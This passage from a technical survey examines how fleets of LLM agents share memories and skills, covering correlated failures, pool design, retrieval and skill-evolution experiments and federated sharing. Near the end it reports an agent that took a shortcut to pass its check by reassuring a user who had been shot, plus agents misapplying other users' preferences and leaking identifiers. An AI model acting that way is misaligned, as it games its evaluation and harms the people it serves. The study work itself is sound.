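This term is zero for a task that the model gets wrong regardless of its notes. It is large for a task that depends on a fact the model can't know from training, such as the port of the invoice service. Suppose each instance has a 1 percent chance of writing down the wrong port, and a wrong port always makes the task fail. With private notes, two given instances fail together once in 10,000 cases. With one shared note, they fail together once in 100. Sharing therefore correlates failures most on tasks that need local knowledge, which are also the tasks where a pool is most useful.

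Pooling can also make notes more accurate, because an evolver can compare evidence from many instances. If that reduces the chance of a wrong port from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, average failures in a fleet of 1,000 fall from 10 to 1, but all 1,000 instances still fail together when the note is wrong. The shared note would have to be wrong in only 1 of 10,000 cases for two instances to fail together as rarely as they did with private notes.

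Comparing evidence works only if the instances reached their conclusions separately. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes monoculture, which comes from using the same model, from conformity, which develops as agents influence one another. Conformity can be misleading. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that after three rounds of debate between copies of a model, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93 percent, but their shared error was practically unchanged. Similarly, twenty instances that have all read the note about port 8443 and repeat it in their reports provide only one piece of evidence. An evolver can distinguish repeated reports from independent ones only if it has a record of what each instance had read.

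Evidence from agents with real shared stores is more indirect. *Always-On Agents* cites work in which harmful content spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. It also cites a study in which biased judgements in stored trajectories affected later agents, and which found no safe level of contamination. Neither finding shows how large the added term is for ordinary mistakes.

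### What diversity costs

The simplest way to remove the added risk is to stop sharing, but then every instance has to learn everything for itself. A compromise is to divide the fleet into G separate pools. Each pool then has to learn a remedy once, so the previous section's estimate of 1 + Mkpd failures becomes G + Mkpd.

The table applies this to the same fleet of 1,000, in which about two instances fail while a lesson is on its way. It also assumes each pool has an independent 1 percent chance of adopting a wrong lesson. In every row, wrong lessons mislead an average of 10 instances.

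| Separate pools | Failures before every pool knows the remedy | Instances that one wrong lesson reaches | Chance of at least one wrong lesson | Standard deviation of instances misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 1% | 99 |
| 5 | 7 | 200 | 5% | 44 |
| 20 | 22 | 50 | 18% | 22 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 | almost 100% | 3 |

Dividing the fleet into five pools causes four extra failures but limits the damage from one wrong lesson to a fifth of the fleet. The extra failures matter little if each one delays an invoice, but a lot if each one crashes a vehicle. Smaller pools also learn more slowly, because a pool of 200 instances encounters this failure about once every two and a half days, while the undivided fleet encounters it twice a day.

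Another drawback of using different models is that some will be worse than the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies of one model, yet no mixture significantly beat the best model. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second method can even cancel the benefit of diversity if it is so unreliable that it often fails where the first does.

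Diverse software also used to be expensive to build, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. Keeping teams apart still has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing valued that communication as a defence against mistakes in the requirements. A fleet faces the same trade-off, since an instance in one pool can't correct a mistake in another if the pools share nothing.

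### Partly separate pools

Several designs share some knowledge between groups and keep the rest separate. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that share guidance on how to do a task but look up preferences only in their own user's store. This prevents an agent from applying one user's preferences to another, though wrong guidance can still reach everyone. Stricter checks on shared guidance can also leave agents without useful guidance.

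*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service, MemClaw, that sets the boundaries by rule. Each entry has a scope that determines who may read it, a record of its origin, and a policy on whether it may be shared with other groups. A company could use such rules to share a lesson about the invoice port within the finance department first, and with other departments only after agents in a second pool had found the same port independently. The delay would also preserve some variety of opinion, which protects sparsely connected groups in the Zollman effect.

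Separate pools are less independent than the table assumes if they all run the same model. An evolver that misreads a certain kind of error message will probably misread it in all five pools, in which case the operator gets slower learning and little protection. Different models can still all follow the same wrong note if they read one store. Protecting a fleet against both problems requires some separation between stores and some variety in models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends this combination in its analysis of how failures spread from agent to agent. Above a critical level of connection, one compromised agent can set off a cascade through the fleet, and both separation and mixed models help keep the fleet below that level. But the paper also finds a risk that diversity cannot remove. Even if every agent runs a different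 model, some conditions make all of them more likely to fail at once, much as certain inputs made several of Knight and Leveson's programs fail together.

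## Experiments: agents that retrieve one another's records

In the theory of pooling, a shared lesson helps any agent that reads it. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption by letting language-model agents look up records that other agents left in a common store. Agents with such a store usually succeed more often than agents without one, but the size of the difference depends heavily on what the agents without it are allowed to remember.

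### Finding a record in the middle of a task

An agent that searches a store only at the start of a task, using the user's request, will miss records about trouble it runs into later. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, index trajectories so that an agent can search from any point in a task. For each step of a trajectory, they store a *key* and a *value*. The key contains the task, the previous five steps and what the agent could see at that point. The value contains the next five steps and their results. When another agent needs help, the software builds a key from that agent's task and recent steps, then looks for the most similar keys in the store.

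In the invoice example, an instance whose connection to port 8080 has just been refused would match the earlier instance's record at the same point. It would retrieve the steps that followed, searching the configuration files and connecting to port 8443. At each step, a separate call to a language model determines whether a new lookup is worthwhile, and each lookup returns only one record.

A record of a similar situation isn't always useful, so Kim and colleagues added a *ranker*, a small model that reorders the 20 most similar records. To train it, they had an agent attempt a task without help, then rewound the attempt to a random step. The agent continued from there several times, each time with a different record from the store. The ranker learned to predict the agent's score with a given record minus its score without help. It used 44 features, including the record's length, how closely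 its situation matched the agent's, and the benchmark scores of the model that produced the record.

The team tested 34 models, from small Llama models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the text game ALFWorld, the agent does household chores such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a side table. The models completed 47 percent of the 274 test tasks without retrieval, 55 percent with the most similar record, and 64 percent with the best of three rankers. The average number of steps fell from 11.8 to 10.3.

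The improvement was much smaller on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The success rate rose from 18 to 20 percent, or two more tasks out of 88, and no ranker raised it further. The rankers had only 290 labelled records to learn from on WebArena, compared with 3,550 on ALFWorld.

In separate tests of two models, Kim and colleagues found that retrieval also reduced the tokens used per completed task by 11 to 34 percent. Retrieved records usually made each attempt's input longer, but more attempts succeeded.

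The reader's gain hardly depended on whether the contributing model was stronger. The correlation between that gain and the difference in the models' abilities was never above 0.09. On ALFWorld, only 51 percent of contributor-reader pairs showed any gain with similarity search alone, and the best ranker raised this to 61 percent.

Three contributors produced 98.6 percent of the ALFWorld store, and one of them, a program trained specifically for the game, produced 78 percent. The other 31 contributed 1.4 percent of the store but 32 percent of the records that agents retrieved. So a contributor that writes a lot doesn't automatically dominate what others read. One that writes records to match common searches might, but Kim and colleagues didn't test hostile contributors. They also stored only successful trajectories, so an agent can learn from the store that an approach fails only if a successful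 attempt happens to include that failure.

### Sharing procedures but not preferences

Kim and colleagues compared retrieval with having no memory, so their experiment can't show whether agents benefit more from one another's records than from their own. An agent's own records can help a lot. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, a small model's success rate rose by about 20 points when it could see its earlier attempts.

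*Learning from Others, Acting for You* separates the effect of a shared pool from that of an agent's private memory. Its system, ShareMem, gives each user an agent with a private memory of preferences and procedures, and adds a shared pool of procedures. The control is the same agent without the pool.

A shared procedure names the preferences that matter but leaves out their values. For a coding task, the procedure might be to check the user's naming convention before writing a function. The agent then looks up the convention in its own user's store, and the software blocks access to anyone else's. A language model edits the user's private procedures by adding, replacing or removing entries. Any changes then go to a second editor, which decides how to update the shared pool. When an agent starts a task, it receives up to five procedures in total, private and shared, with those from the same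 website or type of task first.

The largest gains came on Mind2Web, a benchmark in which the agent must choose the right element and action at each step on recorded pages from real websites. The experiment had 20 simulated users. Each website's training examples went to one user and its test tasks to another, so no agent had private experience of the site it was tested on. Averaged over four models, agents got 36.0 percent of steps right with no memory, 43.3 percent with private memory, and 46.5 percent with both private memory and the pool. About 70 percent of the total improvement came from private memory, even though that memory concerned other websites. For individual models, the pool added between 2.4 and 4.1 percentage points.

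The shared pool helped less on the other two benchmarks. On VitaBench 2.0, where agents order deliveries and arrange travel for 56 users, it raised average success by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On MemoryCode, which tests whether agents still follow coding instructions from earlier sessions, it added 0.2 to 2.9 points on a scale of 100. Knowing the user's own preferences helped far more on both. Qwen 3.6-27B, for example, succeeded in 7.0 percent of VitaBench tasks with no memory and 26.9 percent with preferences. Adding private procedures did not improve that rate, while adding the shared pool raised it to 29.1 percent.

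*Learning from Others, Acting for You* also tested letting agents read every user's preferences. Each agent saw ten preferences at a time, at least seven of them from its own user if that many were available. The prompt labelled the rest as other people's and instructed the agent not to let them override its own user's. Average success on VitaBench was still 0.2 to 3.2 points lower for all four models than when preferences stayed private. On MemoryCode, Gemma 4-26B's score fell from 57.6 to 50.1. An audit of failed tasks found that agents sometimes applied another user's preference despite the labels. This happened in about 3.5 percent of the VitaBench failures in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, and in 10.7 percent of Gemma's on MemoryCode.

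### When the reader already has the experience

A pool helps an agent less when the agent's own user has already done similar work. ShareMem measured this by changing only which users received which Mind2Web training examples. When no agent had private experience of the website it was tested on, the pool raised success by 4.1 points. When agents had such experience for about half of the test tasks, the gain was 1.3 points. When they had it for nearly all of the tasks, success was 0.1 points lower with the pool.

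This fits the theory, since an instance that has already learned a lesson gains nothing from finding it in the pool. A company should therefore expect a pool to help most with new users, new tools and rare problems, and to be least useful to an instance that has done the same few jobs for months and kept its notes.

The Mind2Web gains also depended on who produced the records. The training examples were demonstrations by people. When the researchers replaced them with recordings of an agent's own attempts, mistakes included, success fell from 46.6 to 40.7 percent with the pool and from 41.9 to 40.4 percent without it. The pool's advantage therefore shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Most records in a real fleet would come from agents, so this result is a more realistic guide than the headline gains.

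Filtering the records recovered some of the advantage. In another ShareMem test, agents began with empty memories and kept only attempts in which enough of the steps were right. Sharing added 0.7 points when the threshold was half of the steps and 2.8 points when it was 90 percent. About half of this increase came from the agents that shared, which did better under the stricter filter. The other half came from the agents that didn't share, which did worse because the filter left them with few records. A fleet that shares can filter more strictly because its members don't each need enough good records of their own.

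### Larger stores and better stores

On ALFWorld, success rose steadily as Kim and colleagues increased the store from 10 to 100 percent of its full size. On WebArena, success dipped when the store was half full, then rose to its highest level, 20.9 percent, at full size. The researchers suggest that a medium-sized store has enough records to produce plausible matches but not enough to reliably include good ones. With only 88 test tasks, chance could also explain the dip.

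A large store can also be full of near-duplicates. A version of ShareMem that could only add entries built shared pools of 462 to 493 entries on the three MemoryCode test sets. With editing, the pools had 40, 17 and 1 entries, and agents scored higher on all three sets. On the set with one shared entry, they scored 71.7, compared with 68.6 using the unedited pool of 493. The private memories also differed between the two versions, so the size of the shared pool may not be the only cause. Still, an agent that can read only five entries gains little from a store in which dozens make the same point.

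Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, keep their store small by requiring evidence from more than one task. Each completed task casts at most one vote for or against a lesson. The system calculates the lowest share of favourable votes that is statistically plausible, using a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound, and admits the lesson if this is at least 0.35. For a lesson with s favourable votes and none against, the bound is

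s / (s + 2.71).

One favourable vote gives a lesson a score of 0.27, which is too low, and two give it 0.42, which is enough. If one vote goes against the lesson, it needs three in favour. This test is much easier to pass than the one Yang and colleagues proposed, which might require a lesson to raise the success rate by 33 points.

Even this light test helped. When Liao and colleagues used the plain share of favourable votes instead, the store grew from 426 to 736 lessons, and success on ALFWorld fell by 2.3 points in familiar rooms and 1.4 points in unfamiliar ones. But the confidence bound is calculated as if votes were independent, and they aren't if the second agent succeeded by following the first agent's lesson.

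Adding contributors doesn't always help either. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, studied teams of agents that work together on each task and remember earlier ones. Over long series of tasks, smaller teams sometimes did better than larger ones. This result applies only partly to fleets, because the teams also had to coordinate their work, which instances in a fleet normally don't. Wu and colleagues also say that the right entry can become harder to find as more agents write to a common store, and this does apply to fleets.

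### Other agents' records or any help at all

Two more systems show how much the choice of control matters. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distilled lessons from thousands of tasks in other benchmarks and offered them to agents built on two software frameworks. An agent attempts a task, two helper agents review the attempt and look up relevant lessons, and the agent tries again with their advice. *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Mistral-7B, a small model, on servers close to users. A larger model in the cloud analyzed the small agents' trajectories and sent guidance to all of them.

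The table compares success rates with and without the shared records. The rates come from different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Study and test | What the agents had without the shared records | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, ALFWorld | No memory of earlier tasks | 47.1% | 64.3% |
| *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Mind2Web | Their own user's memory | 43.3% | 46.5% |
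| Liao and colleagues, ALFWorld in unfamiliar rooms | Their own memory | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Tang and colleagues, GAIA | A second attempt with advice but no lookup | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, five planning and text games | Memory of the current task only | 3.0% | 6.5% |

The comparison by Liao and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that other agents' experience can help a lot. In rooms with unfamiliar layouts, agents succeeded 97.1 percent of the time with the shared store alone, and adding their private memories raised that by less than a percentage point. The shared lessons kept the order of steps, such as filling a kettle before heating it, but left out details such as where the kettle stood. This was a single comparison on one model, and on a set of planning puzzles, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with MemCo than with no memory.

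Agent KB is usually compared with a single attempt. On GAIA, a 165-question test of general assistants, GPT-4.1 answered 91 questions correctly on the first try and 101 with the full system. Tang and colleagues also ran the system without the lookup of stored experience, and it answered 95 correctly, so four of the ten additional correct answers didn't depend on that experience. The full system corrected 25 of GPT-4.1's errors but introduced 15 new ones, some of which may be ordinary variation between attempts.

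Agent KB also answered only slightly more questions with raw logs (96) than with no lookup. Raw trajectories worked well for Kim and colleagues, probably because their store came from the same game the agents were playing. Records seem to need more distilling when they are reused on tasks less like the ones that produced them.

The gain in CoMIC comes entirely from one of the five games, a block-stacking puzzle with ten test problems. On the other four, average success was slightly lower with shared guidance (3.1 percent) than without it (3.8 percent). The guidance also came from a larger model, whose advice might have helped even if it had studied only one agent's trajectories. Wang and colleagues ran one cleaner comparison, keeping the cloud model the same and adding a stronger agent, GPT-4 Turbo, as a contributor. The small agents' success rose from 6.5 to 7.5 percent.

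### From benchmarks to a live fleet

Benchmarks may understate what a fleet would gain from repeated work. Kim and colleagues normally kept records of the exact test tasks out of the store, reasoning that such matches are rare in practice. When they included those records for one model, its success rate on WebArena rose from 20.0 to 40.4 percent. Exact matches may not be rare in a company whose staff ask for the same report every month or whose agents all connect to the same invoice service.

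In other ways, benchmarks make pooling look easier than it is. ALFWorld doesn't change partway through an experiment, as a live system does when someone moves a service to another port, so a good record stays good. Researchers also know which attempts at a benchmark task succeeded, and Kim and colleagues used this to decide what to store, as did the ShareMem team on VitaBench. A live fleet has to infer success from the user's reaction or another model's judgement. The experiments were also small, with at most a few dozen users or models, and many of the models are much weaker than those companies now use. A stronger model may need less advice about the order of steps in a chore, but it will still lack facts such as an undocumented port number.

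Benchmarks also assume that everyone contributes. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) suggests that employees may share less if a central store makes all their contributions visible, though the evidence on workplace monitoring is mixed. Its design has no central store of knowledge. Each employee's agent keeps its own memory and answers questions from colleagues' agents. A central server relays the encrypted messages and records only who trusts whom on which topics, and which terms different teams use for the same thing.

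Suppose Alice's agent has a question about logging in to a system. It asks Bob's agent, which searches Bob's memory and sends back what it finds, with Bob named as the source. If Bob's agent has nothing useful, it can refer the question to Carol's. Bob can withdraw Alice's access within seconds, but can't take back what her agent has already copied. Other agents also can't get his knowledge while his computer is offline.

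Sundaresan built a working prototype and ran nine tests with three invented employees on one machine. All nine passed, including one in which the prototype matched a question about a "compound registry" to an answer that a colleague had filed under "drug-discovery". The tests show that the software works, but they don't measure whether it helps anyone.

With this design, a wrong entry in Bob's memory reaches only the agents that ask Bob's agent, which limits how many can fail together. But no evolver compares what twenty colleagues learned about the same port, and whoever asked has to check whether the answer is right.

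## Experiments: many users' sessions merged into shared skills

Ma and colleagues built SkillClaw at Alibaba for users of the assistant program OpenClaw. Its core is a central evolver, which Hivemind lacks. SkillClaw rewrites its users' shared skills in a daily cycle.

During the day, each instance works for its own user with the current skills, and the software uploads a record of every session. The software labels each record with the skills the instance used, whether any tool returned an error and roughly how well the session went.

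The software then groups the sessions by skill. Suppose 40 sessions used the skill for summarising chat messages. The evolver reads all 40 together. Because the skill's text was the same in each, differences in outcome suggest where the skill works and where it fails. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the users, tasks and machines also differed. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group, which the evolver searches for recurring procedures worth turning into skills.

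For each group, the evolver can refine the skill, create a new one, or skip the group if the evidence is thin. It reads successes and failures together so that it can correct the parts of a skill that failed without changing the parts that worked.

At night, the system runs the old and new versions of the skill on relevant tasks from the day's sessions, using idle users' environments. A model compares the results for task success and stable execution. If the new version does better, every instance receives it the next morning. Otherwise the old version stays, and the system saves the rejected edit.

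### Six days with eight users

Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days. One model, Qwen3-Max, did the users' tasks, wrote the edits and judged the trials. The tasks came from *WildClawBench* (2026), a set of 60 long tasks in six categories. Ma and colleagues give results for four of the categories, and the table combines these scores with their record of each night's trial.

| Category | Tasks in the benchmark | Score on day 1 | Score on day 6 | Nights with a new edit | Nights with an accepted edit |
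|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 6 | 54.0% | 60.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 11 | 22.7% | 34.6% | 5 | 1 |
| Creative synthesis | 11 | 11.6% | 21.8% | 6 | 1 |
| Safety and alignment | 10 | 24.0% | 32.0% | 5 | 3 |

The gains came from a few edits. In social interaction, the whole gain followed the first night, when the evolver wrote a strict sequence of steps for briefing a company's board from chat messages, replacing a loose description of the task. In search, the only accepted edit added an instruction to check that an input file exists before reading it. The accepted edit for creative work added a similar check of the folder where the benchmark places its files. After the first night, the evolver produced new edits 15 times across the four categories, and 13 of them failed the trial.

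Some of the gains followed nights without edits. The search score rose from 30.0 to 34.6 percent after a night when the system only retested the existing skills. In safety, the system accepted edits on three nights in a row, mostly about what to do when a login to a code repository fails, and the score stayed at 24.0 percent. It rose to 32.0 percent after the fourth night, when the skills again did not change.

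The gains are also small in absolute terms, equivalent to between 0.4 and 1.3 tasks per category if the experiment used every task. Each task has 3 to 27 scoring criteria, and a critical error reduces its score to zero, so one lucky or unlucky attempt can move a category by several points. Ma and colleagues compared later days' results with the first day's, not with results from users who each improved their own skills, so the experiment can't show how much the merging contributed.

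A smaller test shows more clearly which tasks such edits help with. Ma and colleagues wrote three requests based on common failures and ran one round of evolution. Success at saving a report rose from 28.3 to 100 percent once the skill stated the required location and format. Success at working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1 to 48.0 percent.

### Can tested skills get worse?

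Deployed skills can deteriorate, though Ma and colleagues argue that they can't, since only improvements pass the nightly trial. The trial measures how each version did on a few attempts at a few tasks, so a worse version can pass.

Suppose the old and new versions of a skill each solve each of ten tasks half the time. If the system runs each version once on each task, the new one scores higher 41 percent of the time, and the system accepts a useless edit. An edit that lowers the success rate from 50 to 40 percent still scores higher 25 percent of the time. If the evolver proposes an edit this harmful every night, the system has a 76 percent chance of accepting at least one within five nights.

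Testing on more tasks keeps out most harmful edits but not useless ones. With 100 tasks, the harmful edit wins only about 7 percent of the time, but the useless one wins about 47 percent, because ties become rarer. Each useless edit does little damage, but it makes the skill longer for every instance that loads it.

Chance can also raise the score of a skill that nobody has changed. If a skill solves half its tasks and the system tests it on ten tasks a night for six nights, its best nightly score will average about 70 percent. Ma and colleagues carry the best result forward from day to day, so luck could explain the rises in search and safety that followed no edit. Decision analysts use the term *optimizer's curse* for the way luck tends to inflate the highest measured score.

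*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens. Small language models answered school mathematics problems, and another model proposed changes to their instructions. The system tested every change on the same 40 problems and kept any that raised the score. No large improvement was available, yet the system accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, depending on the model, and 72 to 100 percent of them brought no improvement on 120 new problems. These false acceptances did not always do lasting damage. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started, but the largest was no worse overall.

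### Counting what an edit breaks

An edit to a skill can raise the average score and still break tasks that the old version solved. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in skills revised by a single agent, across four models and five benchmarks. Under the usual rule of accepting any edit that raises the average, accepted edits broke 2.4 to 45.6 percent of the tasks the skill had already solved.

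Their remedy is to run both versions on the same tasks and count the w tasks that the edit fixes and the ℓ tasks that it breaks, ignoring the rest. If the edit makes no real difference, each change is as likely to be a fix as a breakage, and the probability of at least w fixes is

Σ C(w + ℓ, k) / 2^(w + ℓ), summed over k from w to w + ℓ.

If an edit were equally likely to fix or break a task, at least five fixes among eight changed results would occur 36 percent of the time, so five fixes and three breakages are weak evidence of improvement. Eight fixes and no breakages would occur only 0.4 percent of the time. The average score rises in both cases, but only the second result passes the customary 5 percent threshold. Wang and colleagues also cap the share of solved tasks that an edit may break, and can count a breakage more heavily than a fix. With these rules, the final score was higher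 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.7 points.

ZayxShawn uses a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The evidence score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 for each fix and by 0.5 for each breakage. The system accepts the edit if the score reaches 20, so an edit with no breakages needs eight fixes. A useless edit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, however long the testing goes on. The system accepted fewer than one change per run with this test in the experiment that had no large improvement to find.

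Both tests limit the error rate for each edit, not for a series of edits, so if an evolver proposes 100 useless edits, up to five can be expected to pass. The tests also reject useful edits that seldom matter. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, an edit that breaks no tasks must fix at least five to pass at the 5 percent level. If a note about a port matters in one task in 100, it would need about 500 test tasks to reach five fixes.

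A system can reverse bad edits instead of keeping them out. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) describes an evolver that keeps every edit it writes and stores all earlier versions with their results, so that in a later round it can find what an edit broke and undo it. In all six runs, the last version did better on validation tasks than the agent did with no skill. This approach suits a benchmark, where a bad round wastes only computing time. In a fleet, every instance would work with the bad edit until the next round, so the harm depends on how quickly the operator can notice the fault and roll it back.

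### Tasks missing from the trial

Suppose the invoice skill makes the agent look up the port in a configuration file each time, and the evolver replaces this step with "use port 8443". The day's 40 test tasks include 36 from head office and four from a subsidiary whose service still listens on 8080. The old version solves 27 of the head-office tasks and all four of the subsidiary's, for a total of 31. The new version solves 34 of the head-office tasks and none of the subsidiary's, for a total of 34. A trial that compares only average scores therefore accepts the edit, and the subsidiary's staff can no longer get their invoices.

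Counting fixes and breakages would catch this, since seven fixes to four breakages could easily happen by chance. But if the subsidiary requests invoices only at the end of the month, a mid-month trial contains none of its tasks, and no statistical test can detect the problem. SkillClaw draws its test tasks from a single day's sessions, so skills for rare work are most at risk of going untested.

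The software that runs the agent can matter as much as the task. In *EvoClawBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 18.6 percent on OpenClaw without skills and 1.1 percent when it used skills it had written itself. On another agent program, nanobot, it scored above 96 percent either way. A trial on only one of these programs would be misleading about a fleet that uses both.

### Merging many edits at once

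SkillClaw revises its skills every night, so each edit builds on earlier ones. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this dependence on order by analysing each trajectory separately before changing any skills.

An agent attempts a set of tasks with the existing skill. For each attempt, a separate copy of the model proposes an edit to the skill. Copies assigned to failures can open the agent's files, compare the output with the correct answer and try out a fix, and they propose nothing if they can't explain the failure. The model then merges the edits in groups of up to 32, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts, and repeats this with the merged edits until one remains. Merging 323 edits takes two rounds.

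The merging instructions favour advice that recurs in many separate edits. In one run on spreadsheet tasks, 55 percent of the 323 edits called for recalculating formulas after writing them and checking the results, so this advice went into the main skill. Advice for unusual cases, such as reading the colours of cells, went into reference files that an agent opens only when needed. These files keep some of the detail that distilling usually discards.

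Ni and colleagues used 200 spreadsheet tasks to improve a skill written by Anthropic, then tested it on 200 other tasks. Success rose from 48.3 to 69.8 percent for a model with 122 billion parameters. For a 35-billion-parameter model, the original skill lowered success from 19.0 percent with no skill to 9.7 percent, but the model's own revision of the skill raised it to 29.7 percent. A fleet that mixes large and small models can therefore perform worse with a skill that helps one of them.

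In a comparison using only failed trajectories, merging all the edits at once took about 3 minutes and gave the larger model a success rate of 65.8 percent. Revising the skill after each trajectory took about an hour and gave 61.8 percent. The difference in success rate is no bigger than the usual variation between runs, so speed is the stronger reason to merge the edits at once.

Ni and colleagues also tried adding edits one at a time, each time choosing the one that scored best on 32 test tasks. At one step, the skill fixed 57 evaluation tasks and broke 21. At another, it fixed 26 and broke 46, even though the chosen edit had not lowered the score on the 32 test tasks. Merging all the edits did better than any of these selections. So an edit's value depends on what else is in the skill, and testing edits separately can't guarantee a good combination.

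Trace2Skill's analysis relied on correct answers, which live fleets often lack. When Ni and colleagues had the model propose edits from the logs of failed tasks alone, its diagnosis strongly agreed with the fuller analysis in only 4 of 33 cases. Where the log contained a parsing error, the model identified it as the cause of the failure 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when it could inspect the files and test a fix. An evolver with only session records may similarly mistake the most visible error for the cause.

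### Sending text instead of sessions

SkillClaw gathers users' full sessions in one place, which separate companies could rarely allow. Three other systems leave the sessions with their owners and exchange only text distilled from them: *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *FedAgentKE* (Li, Bai and Song, 2026). A server can average changes to model weights, but it needs another way to combine text.

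| System | What participants send | How the server merges it | Trial before release | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Step-by-step accounts of when and how to use a technique | Groups related accounts and writes general insights from them | None | 11.9 points over agents with no shared knowledge |
| Lan and colleagues | Edits to named rules and notes on failures | Removes duplicates and combines the rest, using a record of earlier attempts | Participants score the new skill on private tasks | 4.3 points over participants that each improve their own skill |
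| Li and colleagues | Workflows and corrections, with a score for usefulness | Groups similar items and keeps the best-scoring one from each group | None | 13 to 19 points over agents with no shared knowledge |

Li and colleagues report the largest gains, but these are the hardest to interpret. They divided the tasks of GAIA, the test also used for Agent KB, among three participants. One type of agent scored 41.2 percent without sharing, 54.5 percent after two rounds and 74.5 percent after five. But in describing the setup, they mention no tasks held back for testing, so agents may have retried tasks whose solutions were already in the pool. Kim and colleagues found that including records of the exact test tasks could double an agent's success rate. Li and colleagues also did not compare these agents with ones that kept only their own lessons. Keeping a single item from each group is a simple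 way to settle conflicts, but it can discard a lesson that was correct for one participant in favour of one that was correct for another.

Lan and colleagues have the better control, because their comparison participants also improved their skills, but separately. Three of the ten participants contributed in each round. The shared skill did better than the separately improved ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 10.1 points, and the median result was only 0.8 points below that of a system with all the data in one place. Part of the gain came from a record of earlier failures and rejected edits, which helps both the participants and the server avoid repeating them. When participants did not have this record in their next round of work, success on a question-answering test fell from 78.6 to 76.9 percent.

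Their trial uses only the combined score, so it has the same weaknesses as SkillClaw's, and it also accepts ties. In the ten-task example, accepting ties would raise a useless edit's chance of getting in from 41 to 59 percent. An edit that makes one participant's tasks worse can also get in if the others gain enough.

Distilled text can still reveal private details. Lan and colleagues use one model to remove names and identifiers from each contribution and a second to check the result against a list of private values. With the first model, 81 percent of contributions passed the check at the first attempt, compared with 33 percent without it. But a list can't include every revealing detail, and Yao and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy either.

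Yao and colleagues ran a control without sharing, in which each agent built a library only from its own accounts. The shared library beat these private libraries by an average of 8.5 points across the same seven tests used for the 11.9-point gain. The advantage ranged from 1.0 point on ClawEval, a set of everyday assistant tasks, to 14.8 on held-out tasks from PinchBench, a similar set. In ShareMem's experiment on recorded web pages, by contrast, most of the improvement came from private memory. The difference makes sense because each agent in the everyday tests had learned from only one task and so had little experience of its own.

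How the server merges contributions also matters. On the original PinchBench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 84.1 percent of the time without help. Its success rate fell to 73.9 percent when it read the unmerged accounts of a much weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but rose to 89.9 percent when it read general insights the server had merged from those accounts. Yao and colleagues suggest that comparing many accounts removes mistakes an agent would pick up by reading them separately. But comparison can't remove a mistake that most of the agents share, and the system has no trial to stop such a mistake from reaching everyone.

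## Experiments: wrong lessons that nobody planted

A shared store can fill with bad guidance even if every contributor is honest. Suppose an instance fails to reach the invoice service, clears its cache, and gets through on the second try. The retry worked because the service had finished restarting, but the instance credits the cleared cache and writes "Clear the cache before connecting to the invoice service." *MemRL* (2026), which describes agents that learn which of their memories are worth retrieving, warns that a high value a memory gets from misleading feedback can quickly become entrenched and spread.

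Guidance can also be too broad. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool for removing names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The ShareMem agents that applied one user's preference to another made a similar mistake.

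A correct lesson can become stale. If someone moves the invoice service again, the note about port 8443 becomes wrong, though it looks the same as before. An expiry date limits how long such a note is kept, but doesn't show whether it is still true.

Entries can contradict each other when each comes from a different case. *SKILL-KD* (2026) traces the history of one rule for reading numbers from documents. Edits first made the agent keep units, as in "10 mg", and then made it drop units that the question already stated. The rule was later changed again for currency. In a store that only adds entries, an agent could find instructions both to keep the unit and to drop it.

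Finally, an agent can use a shortcut to pass the check without doing the task. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, a medical agent's memory associated reassurance with good results. When a user said they had been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how such entries affect an agent over time. It tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent worked alone through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, starting with 100 to 180 records in memory and retrieving one to four for each task.

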